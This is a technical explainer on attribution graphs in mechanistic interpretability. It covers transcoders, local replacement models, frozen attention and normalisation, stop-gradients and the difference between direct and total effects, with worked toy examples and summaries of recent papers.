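# How linearisation and gradient restrictions change attribution graphs of transformers

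## What an attribution graph is and how its edges are computed

An attribution graph shows the steps by which a neural network produced one output. Each node represents an internal unit that was active on the given input, and each arrow, or edge, has a number that estimates how much one unit raised or lowered another's activation. Researchers use these graphs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts, mostly to study transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

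*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a typical example. A language model received the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph for that completion has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through units that promote the word's first letter and then to units that promote "DAG".

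Researchers compute the edge weights of an attribution graph from gradients, usually with some of the model's internal quantities held constant. The resulting graph depends on which quantities they hold constant.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. One layer makes two additions at every position:

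x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This is why it makes sense to ask how much each earlier part contributed to a later result.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head's QK circuit compares positions to produce an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the current position reads from itself and from each earlier position. Its OV circuit is a matrix that determines what the head copies from those positions. The output at position i is the sum over positions j of p_ij · W_OV · x_j, where p_ij is the pattern weight, W_OV is the OV matrix and x_j is the input vector at position j. If the pattern is held fixed, the output is linear in the vectors x_j. But the pattern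 depends nonlinearly on those vectors, so the head as a whole is not linear.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting values (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention and MLP layer. LayerNorm, a common variant, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the denominator also depends on the vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

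### Gradient times activation, and where it fails

A simple way to measure a unit's influence on an output f is to multiply the unit's value x_i by the gradient ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which f would change if x_i changed slightly. For a linear function, these products are the units' exact contributions and add up to f. For example, if f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the inputs are 4 and 1, the products are 8 and 3, and f = 11. For a nonlinear function, the gradient describes only the slope at the current point. If a function climbs to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient on the flat part is zero, so the product is also zero, even though the output is high entirely because of the input.

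In transformers the trouble has specific locations. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, checked whether gradient-times-input scores add up to the model's output, a property called conservation, and traced the failures to attention heads and LayerNorm. For LayerNorm they proved that the scores at the layer's inputs sum to the scores at its outputs multiplied by

1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x]),

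where Var[x] is the variance of the entries and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001. Whatever the scores summed to above the layer, they sum to almost nothing below it. The intuition is that doubling the vector leaves the normalised result nearly unchanged, so the gradient registers no benefit from more of everything.

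To fix this, they treated the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators as constants, then computed gradient times input as before. In code this takes a few "detach" calls. The method beat the other explanation methods they tried on most of their text, image and molecule tasks. *LibraGrad* (2024) later reached the same diagnosis for vision transformers and found that LayerNorm's vanishing attribution was the largest factor. The problem also matters for circuit research. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) warns that analyses built on gradient attribution may miss components that generalisation depends on. It studied four-layer transformers that learned to reverse and sort short sequences, so it is unclear how far the warning applies to language models.

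### From neurons to transcoders

Ali and colleagues wanted to know which inputs mattered. A graph of the computation also needs intermediate units, and the choice of units is not obvious. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. An alternative is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of those features respond to one recognisable concept. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built causal graphs from such interpretable features.

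MLP layers are still a problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a feature before an MLP layer influences a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The gradient between the two features therefore holds for only one input. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a "Polish surnames" feature activates some later feature. This result cannot show whether an English surname would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surnames feature would fail to activate it in another sentence.

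Their answer was the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and z lists the feature activations, nearly all of which are zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) that determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec) that it adds to the residual stream when active. Training penalises total feature activity and errors in reproducing the MLP's output.

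With transcoders, one feature's influence through the residual stream on a later feature at the same position simplifies to the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input. Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each type of network, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

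*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) developed much the same idea. When transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention scores are held fixed, every one-step connection between active features is linear, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to attribute an output to the features that produced it.

Ameisen and colleagues then built their graphs on the cross-layer transcoder, a variant introduced by Jack Lindsey and others in 2024. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains in the graph. For *Circuit Tracing*, the team trained versions with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library for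 finding such circuits, and much of the later work with it uses the simpler per-layer transcoders.

### The local replacement model

Swapping every MLP for transcoder features yields a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. The best cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model reproduced the original's next token on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. Small errors compound from layer to layer. To stay close to the original, they build a separate replacement model for each prompt.

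1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Put the transcoder in place of each MLP and record which features are active at which positions. These features become nodes, together with the token embeddings and the logits of the likeliest next tokens.
3. Add back what the transcoder missed, the vector MLP(x) − TC(x). It enters the graph as an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder offers no account of what produced them.
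4. Freeze the attention patterns at their stored values. The heads still copy information through their OV matrices, with fixed weights.
5. Freeze the normalisation denominators. Subtracting the mean can stay, since it is a linear operation.
6. In the backward pass, let no gradient through the MLP outputs, which now consist of feature activations and errors. This instruction is a stop-gradient.

The result is the local replacement model. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the ReLU in each feature, which turns the feature's pre-activation (the ReLU's input) into its activation. Everything between the output of one feature and the input of the next is linear.

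Two papers from 2026 extend the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) freezes the same attention patterns and normalisation factors in Gemma-3-4B-it, which takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does so in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that generates images from text by removing noise in steps. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) uses the same freezing in language models.

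### The edge formula

The edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt. The factor w(s→t), the virtual weight, is the rate at which the target's pre-activation h_t changes per unit of a_s, with everything above frozen. For per-layer transcoders it factors into

w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J e_t,

where d_s is the source's decoder vector, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J is a matrix that carries e_t backwards from the target's layer and position to the source's. J collects every linear route between the two places, along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads. A cross-layer feature needs one such term for each layer it writes to before the target. For an embedding or an error node, the vector itself takes the place of a_s · d_s. When the target is a logit, its unembedding vector,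 minus the average unembedding vector, takes the place of e_t.

One backward pass per target gives all the edges into it. The program injects e_t at the target's input, reads off J e_t at every earlier layer and position, and takes the dot product with what each source wrote there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, attribute from at most 7,500 features per prompt and report times from seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the graph is pruned before anyone looks at it.

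The incoming edges add up. The pre-activation is a dot product of e_t with the normalised stream plus a bias, the stream is a sum of what the sources wrote, and every operation in between is linear or adds a constant. So

h_t = b_t + Σ A(s→t), with the sum over all sources s.

The term b_t collects every constant that has no node: the target's encoder bias, the attention layers' biases, and the decoder biases of earlier transcoders. Yang and colleagues omit the bias term from the sum, and the corresponding formula in *Circuit Tracing* has w where it should have A. Mazur and colleagues derive the identity in full and collect the constants in an "effective bias". They also note that one could count the decoder biases in the error nodes instead, which moves values between nodes without changing the total.

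A toy case makes the sum concrete. Take two token positions and a residual stream of only two numbers.

- At position 1 the stream contains an embedding (2, 0), a feature s with activation 4 and decoder vector (1.5, 0), and an error vector (1, 0). The total is (9, 0).
- At position 2 it contains the embedding (1, 2).
- An attention head at position 2 gives each position a weight of 0.5 and copies the first number into the second slot. It adds 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 1 = 5, so the stream at position 2 becomes (1, 7).
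- Normalisation divides by the root mean square, √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). (The example has no mean subtraction, and no normalisation before the head.)
- The target feature t has encoder vector (1, 2) and bias −0.5, so h_t = 0.2 + 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.5.

With the head's weights frozen at 0.5 and the denominator at 5, one unit of activation in s adds 1.5 at position 1, and the head carries 0.75 of this to position 2. Dividing by 5 gives 0.15, which the encoder vector doubles, so w(s→t) = 0.3 and A(s→t) = 4 · 0.3 = 1.2. The same calculation gives the other edges.

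| Source | Route | Edge to t |
|---|---|---|
| Feature s, position 1 | through the head | 1.2 |
| Embedding, position 1 | through the head | 0.4 |
| Error node, position 1 | through the head | 0.2 |
| Embedding, position 2 | 1.0 along the stream, 0.2 through the head | 1.2 |
| Sum of edges | | 3.0 |
| Bias | | −0.5 |
| Pre-activation h_t | | 2.5 |

### Exact, but exact about what?

The agreement in the last row holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the graph describes the model correctly. The local replacement model's outputs also match the original's by construction, because the error terms are defined as whatever must be added to make them match. Mazur and colleagues checked that match on 512 prompts and found average cosine similarities between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the denoising step. They attributed the shortfall to rounding. A transcoder with random weights would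 pass both checks equally well, since the error nodes would correct all of its errors.

In the toy model, the edge of 1.2 predicts that switching off feature s lowers h_t from 2.5 to 1.3. But the original toy model recomputes its denominator when s is switched off. The stream at position 2 becomes (1, 4), the denominator shrinks to about 2.92, and h_t rises slightly to about 2.59. A stream of two numbers greatly exaggerates this difference, because a single feature supplies most of the vector's length. In real models too, though, the frozen model and the original agree at the stored point but can respond differently to any change.

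Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the replacement and original models respond to perturbations, and this similarity has to be measured.

### Direct effects, total effects and patching

An edge estimates a direct effect, which is the influence of a source on a target that passes through no other node of the graph. Which routes are direct depends on what counts as a node. Attention heads are not nodes in the graphs above, so a route through a head counts as direct, but a route through another transcoder feature does not. The total effect also includes influence that passes through other nodes.

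The interpretation of an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen depends on the difference between direct and total effects. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Some active features represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying their activations by five in cases where a model had failed helped considerably. The "accountant" feature might have raised the score of "an" directly, so they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect. Zeroing then did less damage, and amplifying hurt about as often as it helped. Most likely, much of the influence runs through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

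Both versions of that experiment are related to activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an internal activation with another value (zero, an average, or the value from a different prompt), reruns the model and records how the output changes. If the rest of the model is free to respond, this measures the total effect of a realistically sized change, with no linear approximation. The drawback is that every unit tested needs its own forward pass.

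Attribution patching estimates the same change from a gradient. If the activation would go from a to a′, the estimate is (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all units. When a′ = 0, the estimate is the negative of gradient times activation. An edge in an attribution graph also has the form gradient times activation, but the gradient comes from the frozen model and the output is another node's pre-activation. The estimate is exact within the frozen model, so removing s while holding the other nodes fixed reduces h_t by A(s→t).

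### Four choices behind every edge

Someone who computes such an edge has made four decisions, and each could have gone another way.

- Attention: with frozen patterns, an edge includes what a head copies and leaves out any influence of the source on where the head looks.
- Normalisation: with frozen denominators, an edge leaves out the source's effect on the scale of everything else in the stream. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) defends this, on the grounds that ordinary gradients include the rescaling and so underrate components. Against that, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports an average error of about 50% in GPT-2 Small between attention heads' effects on the logits as computed with stored normalisation values and the effects after recomputing them.
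- The MLP nonlinearity: transcoders replace the MLP altogether, but one can also keep the original neurons as nodes and choose a linear rule to stand in for their activation function. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from neurons with RelP (relevance patching), which puts coefficients from an older attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, in place of the gradients.
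- Where the gradient stops: a stop-gradient at the MLP outputs makes each edge a direct effect, whereas a gradient that continues through later MLPs adds the indirect routes to the same number.

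## Stopping the gradient at MLP outputs: direct and total effects

The stop-gradient that Ameisen and colleagues place at each MLP output can change an edge's size or sign, and it determines whether the edges into a node sum to that node's total input. Research groups differ in where they use it.

### The paths that remain

At each layer, a signal in a transformer can stay where it is in the residual stream, move through an attention head, or pass through the MLP. The ordinary gradient between two points of the model is a sum over every path that combines such steps. A stop-gradient at the MLP outputs deletes every path with an MLP step in it. With frozen attention patterns and normalisation denominators as well, the matrix J in the edge formula becomes

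J = Σ π_p, with the sum over all paths p between source and target.

Here π_p is the product of the path's steps, one for each layer between source and target. A residual step stays at the same position and contributes the identity matrix. A step through a head from position j to position i contributes p_ij · W_OV, the stored attention weight times the head's OV matrix. J runs backwards, from target to source, so it uses the transposes of these matrices. The frozen denominators scale each head step and the target's final input from the residual stream by constants, which Ameisen and colleagues omit from their written expansion.

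For a small case, take a source at position 1 and a target at position 2, two layers further up. Each layer has one head, the stream is a single number, and there is no normalisation. The OV matrix is then a single number too, say 0.2. At position 1 the head can read only position 1, so that attention weight is 1. At position 2 it gives each position a weight of 0.5. Four paths lead from source to target:

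| Lower layer | Upper layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| stay at position 1 | head, position 1 to 2 | 1 · 0.1 = 0.10 |
| head, position 1 to itself | head, position 1 to 2 | 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02 |
| head, position 1 to 2 | stay at position 2 | 0.1 · 1 = 0.10 |
| head, position 1 to 2 | head, position 2 to itself | 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 |

One unit from the source therefore adds 0.23 units at the target. In a real model the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but the backward pass computes their sum without listing them, by multiplying through one layer at a time.

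Because the edge is a sum over paths, it does not show how much each path contributed. A strong positive path along the residual stream and a strong negative one through a head can cancel, leaving the edge near zero. The path along the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt, apart from normalisation, while the weights of paths through heads change with the attention pattern.

### One influence, four numbers

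Three units are enough to show what the stop-gradient does. A source s has activation 2 and feeds both a neuron m and a target t:

m = ReLU(1.5s − 1) = 2

t = 0.5s − 0.4m = 0.2

So s raises t directly and lowers it through m. There are at least four reasonable ways to quantify the influence of s on t.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge, gradient stopped at m | 2 · 0.5 | +1.0 |
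| Unrestricted gradient times activation | 2 · (0.5 − 0.4 · 1.5) | −0.2 |
| Set s to zero, hold m at 2 | t goes from 0.2 to −0.8 | t falls by 1.0 |
| Set s to zero, recompute m | t goes from 0.2 to 0 | t falls by 0.2 |

The direct edge exactly matches the result of the experiment that holds m fixed, because t is then linear in s. Since linearity guarantees the match, it is weak evidence about a real model. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that when attention is frozen in their own interventions, changing a source confirms its direct edges almost automatically, and the informative test is whether the effects further downstream also appear.

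The unrestricted score estimates the last row, but it has the wrong sign here. A score of −0.2 implies that removing s would raise t by 0.2, but t falls by 0.2. The slope is correct for small changes, since t rises to 0.21 if s drops from 2 to 1.9. The estimate fails for full removal because m cannot go below zero. Extending the slope to s = 0 would take m from 2 to −1 and raise t by 1.2, whereas m actually stops at 0 and raises t by 0.8. As s increases from 0, t climbs to about 0.33 at s = 0.67, where m switches on, and then declines slowly. The sign of the effect of s on t therefore depends on whether s is reduced slightly or removed entirely.

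The direct edges into t are +1.0 from s and −0.8 from m. They sum to 0.2, the value of t, because t is a weighted sum of s and m and each edge is one term of it. The unrestricted scores are −0.2 for s and −0.8 for m, which sum to −1.0. This total includes the route through m twice, because the score for m already covers m's whole effect on t and the score for s includes another −1.2 for its influence through m. Removing that −1.2 brings the sum back to 0.2.

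Unrestricted scores do add up when no scored unit lies upstream of another. In this example, only s and the bias of −1 inside m have nothing upstream. The score of s is −0.2 and the score of the bias is (−1) · (−0.4) = +0.4, which sum to 0.2. Unrestricted scores are therefore suitable for dividing an output among the inputs, but a graph with nodes at every depth needs direct edges for each node's incoming edges to account for its value.

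The graph still contains the indirect influence, but on other edges. The edge from s to m is 2 · 1.5 = 3.0, and adding the bias gives m its value of 2. So s accounts for 150% of m, and 150% of m's edge to t is −1.2. Adding the direct +1.0 gives −0.2, the unrestricted score. Multiplying along the paths of a graph therefore recovers the unrestricted estimate, including its error about what happens when m reaches zero.

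### Direct relative to which nodes?

The example treated m as a node. Suppose it is not one. The gradient can then either pass through m or stop there, which gives three graphs of the same arithmetic:

| Graph | Edge s→t | Edge m→t | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m is a node | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| m is not a node, gradient passes through | −0.2 | none | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| m is not a node, gradient stops at m | +1.0 | none | −0.8 | 0.2 |

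All three are correct decompositions of t. The last row resembles what happens when a transcoder misses part of an MLP's output. The missing part acts on t through an error node, and the graph doesn't show that s caused it, so the +1.0 edge looks like all of s's influence on t. By contrast, adding nodes for attention heads' outputs would replace an edge that runs only through a head with edges into and out of that head's node.

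The choice of transcoder also changes the edges. Suppose a feature a in one layer writes 1 unit of "Copenhagen" to the stream, and a feature b in the next layer reads it and writes 2 more. A later target t reads all 3. With per-layer transcoders, t has an edge of 1 from a and an edge of 2 from b, and there is another edge from a to b. With a cross-layer transcoder, a can write all 3 units itself, 1 in its own layer and 2 in the next, so b is unnecessary. The "direct effect" of a on t then rises from 1 to 3, although the contents of the stream are the same.

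Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this shortens graphs. They averaged the number of edges on paths from the input tokens to the output, giving more weight to influential paths. The average was 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones, each with 10 million features. They print these figures beside graphs of a single prompt about capital cities, so it is unclear whether they are averages over many prompts.

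Much of the shortening comes from collapsing chains of features that repeatedly amplify the same information. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so after normalisation, information from earlier layers has less effect unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces this path with Copenhagen features from layer 1 only.

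The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break the chain, but it can misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to it.

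Cross-layer features also complicate interventions. Adding such a feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to while the model runs can count the change twice, because the original model may produce part of the later output from the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs once, before the run, and fix the MLP outputs at those values over a chosen range of layers.

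### When the routes nearly cancel

In the example, the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a common reason why attribution patching misses important units. Attribution patching uses the unrestricted gradient, so it estimates the sum of the two effects. Suppose a unit's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. This is a tenth of the true total, so the unit drops far down the ranking.

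Their remedy is GradDrop. For each of the model's L layers in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and recomputes every unit's estimate. It then averages the sizes of these estimates, ignoring their signs:

score(n) = 1/(L − 1) · Σ |estimate for n with layer ℓ dropped|, with the sum over all layers ℓ.

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the unit's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the unit above is in layer 1 of a three-layer model and its indirect route runs only through layer 2. Dropping layer 1 gives 0, dropping layer 2 gives 10, and dropping layer 3 gives 0.1, so the score is 10.1 / 2 = 5.05.

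The true effect was 1, so GradDrop has replaced an estimate that was ten times too small with one that is five times too large. This is an improvement for Kramár and colleagues' purpose, because they use the scores to shortlist units and then check each one by real activation patching. An inflated score leads to one unnecessary run, but a unit left off the shortlist is never checked. GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. Its score would be much less useful as an edge weight, since it has no sign and the scores don't sum to a meaningful total.

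The evidence that cancellation causes the misses is suggestive but limited. Kramár and colleagues tested single neurons in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, taking replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing. For the three worst misses that GradDrop repaired, the ratios of direct to total effect size were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that other routes cancelled nearly all of a large direct effect, as the explanation requires. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect routes.

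They also found that cancellation depends heavily on the particular pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when they average over many pairs. An attribution graph normally covers one prompt, so averaging can't reduce the cancellation. Stopping the gradient at every MLP prevents MLP routes from cancelling a direct edge, because it removes all those routes from the edge. The opposing influence is then spread over other edges, so a reader has to look for it there.

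### Direct edges between neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build graphs from a model's original MLP neurons, without transcoders. They compute gradients with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear stand-ins. The edge from neuron s to neuron t is s's activation times the gradient of t with respect to s. They stop the gradient at every MLP layer between the two neurons, so the edge measures only the direct effect of s on t.

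They then convert each edge into a "flow", the amount of the output they attribute to that connection, by dividing the edge by t's activation and multiplying by t's own score for the output.

Arora and colleagues compared edges computed with and without stopping the gradient at MLP outputs. They used subject–verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which allows up to 500,000 edges per example. They kept the strongest edges and removed any neuron left with no incoming edges or no outgoing edges. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measured faithfulness, which is how much of the original model's preference for the correct verb remained.

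Direct edges reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, beating both total-effect edges and a version based on integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value. (The paper describes 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, although it would be 20% of 500,000.) A likely reason is that total-effect scoring can give a small weight to an edge with a large direct effect. In the three-unit example, it gives the edge from s to t a weight of only −0.2, so pruning would probably remove the edge even though its direct effect is +1.0.

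The test evaluates individual edges only indirectly, because the ablation, as Arora and colleagues define it, replaces the activations of neurons rather than cutting single connections. An edge score therefore does well if it keeps the right neurons in the circuit, even if some of the edges between them are wrong.

Their case studies use both kinds of gradient. To study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they scored neurons without the stop-gradient and edges between neurons with it. This division makes sense if the model reaches the answer in several steps. The neurons they associate with Dallas are in layers 0 and 5, some of the Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21, and the neurons that promote "Austin" are in layers 30 and 31. A Dallas neuron that acts mainly through Texas neurons could have a small direct effect on the answer and still be essential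 to it.

### Ranking neurons with and without the stop

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) applied the stop-gradient to node scores too. They studied how subject–verb agreement develops as Pythia models train, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural ("The guard near the doctors", "The guards near the doctors"). A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb, again from a linearised model. To score one layer's neurons, they detach the outputs of all other MLPs, so the gradient reaches that layer only along the residual stream and through attention.

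They do not claim that this is the neutral choice. They say that stopping the gradient underweights neurons whose contribution depends on later MLPs, while letting it through can count the same effect twice, once for an upstream neuron and once for the downstream neuron that passes it on. The three-unit example has both problems, since the direct score for s omits its effect through m, and the unrestricted scores for s and m overlap. The underweighting probably matters in practice, because a direct-only ranking would likely place the planned-word features in Hanna and Ameisen's "a"/"an" experiment too low.

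Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters, without stopping the gradient. The direct and unrestricted rankings share 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons of the final circuit are in the top 35 of both rankings. The circuit's agreement with the unrestricted ranking is better evidence, because that ranking was not used to select candidates for the circuit, whereas a high direct score was one way for a neuron to become a candidate.

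The claim they most wanted to protect is that the circuit becomes sparser during training while the model's performance hardly changes. At the subject's position, they estimate that Pythia-1b needs 555 neurons after 2,000 training steps to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency, and 31 at the end. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the circuit's activations take their average values. Sufficiency measures how far the model moves towards the other verb when the circuit receives its activations from the other sentence. The comparison of the two scoring methods came out as follows:

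| Training step | Scoring | Necessity, 1,024 neurons | Sufficiency, 1,024 neurons | Necessity, top 16 | Sufficiency, top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | direct | 89.4% | 92.7% | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| 2,000 | total | 88.8% | 92.5% | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| 143,000 | direct | 97.6% | 98.7% | 51.7% | 64.6% |
| 143,000 | total | 94.9% | 94.9% | 54.9% | 66.3% |

The columns for 1,024 neurons describe circuits that also include the relevant attention heads. The last two columns show how much of the improvement over the heads alone comes from the 16 highest-ranked neurons. Under either method, those 16 neurons account for little of that improvement early in training and more than half of it at the end, so the claim about sparsity does not depend on the stop-gradient. The larger pools perform almost equally well despite sharing only about a third of their neurons, so a neuron's place several hundred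 ranks down either list is poor evidence that the model depends on it.

As a further check, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons with IG, averaging the gradients as they moved each layer's activations in eight steps from their values in the other sentence to those in the original. At the final checkpoint, the IG and RelP rankings share 44 of their top 50 neurons, and again all 18 circuit neurons are in the top 35 of both. IG also uses a different baseline from RelP, the other sentence's activations instead of zero, but this probably matters little. When Yao and colleagues changed only the baseline within RelP, the top 50 neurons stayed in the same order and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same.

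These comparisons cover only rankings of neurons and one conclusion about sparsity, for a single grammatical task in a single model. Yao and colleagues traced the connections between neurons and attention heads by intervening on the model, so those connections do not depend on the choice of gradient. They did not build a full graph of edges with and without the stop-gradient, and stable rankings do not guarantee stable edges. In the three-unit example, the edge from s to t changes from +1.0 to −0.2 when the gradient can flow through m.

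## Freezing attention patterns

An edge computed with frozen attention patterns omits any effect the source node has on where a head attends, and on some prompts that effect is most of the explanation.

### Two routes through a head

A head's attention pattern comes from scores, one for each pair of positions:

S_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

p_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)

Here x_i is the vector at the query position, x_j is the vector at a key position it attends to, W_QK is the head's matrix for comparing the two, and d is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors. The softmax in the second line turns the scores into the attention pattern's weights p_ij, and the head's output is o_i = Σ_j p_ij W_OV x_j.

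Suppose a feature changes the vectors by Δx. The head's output then changes by exactly

Δo_i = Σ_j p_ij W_OV Δx_j + Σ_j Δp_ij W_OV (x_j + Δx_j).

The first sum is the value route, where the head reads from the same positions in the same proportions, but the content at those positions changes. The second sum is the query-key route, where the proportions change. A feature at the reading position changes the query, and with it every score in the row. A feature at position j changes a key, which affects only the score S_ij in that row. Freezing the pattern sets every Δp_ij to zero, leaving only the first sum.

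For example, suppose a head attends to two positions. Position 1 holds a content feature with value 1, and position 2 has value 0. Position 1 also has a marker feature that adds 3 to its attention score but nothing to its value. The scores are 3 and 0, the weights are 0.953 and 0.047, and the output is 0.953. Without the marker, both weights and the output would be 0.5. The marker is therefore responsible for nearly half of the output, but in a frozen graph its edge is zero and the content feature's edge is 0.953. The edges still add up to the output, so checking their sum would not reveal that the marker's effect is missing.

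### "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues give two prompts for which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". The first is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges correctly indicate that the model produced "Sally" because the word occurred earlier in the text, but this is hardly informative.

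The graph doesn't show why the heads read from that token rather than another. Small transformers solve such prompts with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. "Sally" is the right token to copy because it followed "Aunt". "Sally" corresponds to the content in the example above, and "came after Aunt" to the marker. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain this behaviour in small models, so in this respect their graphs explain less than those methods did.

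The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The main edge comes from a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", and another edge comes directly from the "B" token. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Through further manual work, the team found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the team could only guess how they steered attention.

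Milder cases may occur in graphs that otherwise look complete. In the acronym graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. The image-generation graphs of Mazur and colleagues, where text and image positions share attention layers, have the same gap. A word gets no edge if it only changes which positions an image position attends to.

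### Explaining the attention scores

The score S_ij is easier to explain than the pattern, because it is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to add the missing half. They write the vectors at both positions as sums of sparse autoencoder features and multiply out the product. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) prints the expansion in full:

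S = (1/√d) · [ Σ_m Σ_n z_m z′_n (q_m · k_n) + Σ_m z_m (q_m · k_b) + Σ_n z′_n (q_b · k_n) + q_b · k_b ]

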